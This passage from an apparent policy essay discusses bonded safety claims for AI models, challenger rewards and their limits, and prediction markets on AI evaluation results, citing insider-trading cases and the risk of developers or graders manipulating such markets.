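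A challenger spends $300,000 running the tasks. If the model solves at least 25, the challenger posts a $500,000 bond and submits the evidence. The challenger forfeits the bond if the challenge fails and earns 5% of the deposit, or about $17 million, if it succeeds. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the test is worth running when the claim has more than about a 2% chance of being false.

A successful challenger should receive only a small part of the developer's deposit. If the challenger received all of it, a dishonest developer could arrange for a friend to challenge first and return the money. The rest should go to the state or to people harmed by the false claim. If the integrity unit kept it, the unit would have a conflict of interest because it would profit from ruling against developers.

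Bonded claims have serious limits:

- Some harms appear too slowly. If a model's help with a weapon comes to light after three years, a 90-day claim has long expired. Keeping $346 million on deposit for three years would cost about $83 million in interest.
- Some harms are too large. The same deposit would cover about 0.03% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Nor could a challenger disprove a claim that the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1%.
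- The wording can be disputed. In the earlier hacking test, the claim would be false if the reviewer rejected two of the five doubtful successes and true if the reviewer rejected all five.
- Open challenges can be dangerous. A public reward for getting a model to help with a biological weapon would pay people to discover how to do it, so only vetted testers should take part.

Whether challenges work also depends on who rules on them. An independent panel would be safer than a vote among people who might have a stake in the outcome, but traders and developers would have to trust the panel.

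Large deposits would also favour rich companies. Start-ups usually gain less from an early release, so they could post smaller deposits or pay an insurer to provide the money. Bonded claims are most useful for abilities that a test can measure within weeks.

### Could betting markets provide a warning?

People could also bet on AI results directly, for example on whether a new model will score above a danger threshold in an outside test by March. If the price of "Yes" rose from 10 cents to 50 without any public news, an integrity unit would have reason to ask questions, as a bookmaker would after a sudden change in a match's odds.

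Insiders are the most likely to know the answer, and some already seem to have traded on what they know. OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades.

The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since 2023. In one case, 13 new wallets staked $309,486 before the launch of OpenAI's web browser, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* says Unusual Whales' criteria included the age of each account, its trading history and the size of its bets. These patterns are grounds for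 suspicion, but an outsider who believed a rumour could also open an account and bet heavily.

In May, prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with using inside information about what people were searching for to make more than $1 million on Polymarket (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

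A case at KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms, is closer to AI evaluation because it involves an auditor. Nineteen linked Polymarket accounts placed 42 bets on whether 18 companies that KPMG audited would beat their profit forecasts. The accounts lost only one bet and made about $22,000, according to InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. In September, American authorities were preparing to charge a KPMG employee. KPMG said it had zero tolerance for trading on clients' private information.

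The winning record is not conclusive on its own, because its significance depends on how likely each bet was to win. A bettor with a 75% chance of winning each bet would win at least 41 out of 42 about once in 12,000 attempts. If every bet were on a strong favourite with a 90% chance, this would happen about 7% of the time. The same accounts did much worse on companies with other auditors, which is better evidence because general skill at predicting profits wouldn't explain the difference.

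*KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) puts the exposure on the exchanges rather than the auditor. Exchanges can look for insiders to some extent. Kalshi compares customers' names with lists of campaign staff who may not bet on elections, and searches social media and employment records. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). AI developers and evaluators could give exchanges similar lists of staff, although this wouldn't catch an employee who used a friend's account.

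Developers and evaluators should ban their staff from betting on safety results, as sports ban referees from betting on their own matches, even though insider bets can make prices more accurate and could serve as a kind of anonymous tip. Someone grading an AI model who had bought 100,000 "Pass" shares at 60 cents each would make $40,000 by passing it. Employees who knew about a bad result would also have a reason to keep it secret until they had finished buying.

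Developers could manipulate the price too. In a market with few traders, spending $100,000 on "No" shares might keep the apparent risk low. For a company trying to avoid a $277 million delay, this would be a cheap way to hide a warning. A sudden price rise would justify an inquiry, but a low price would not be evidence that the model was safe.
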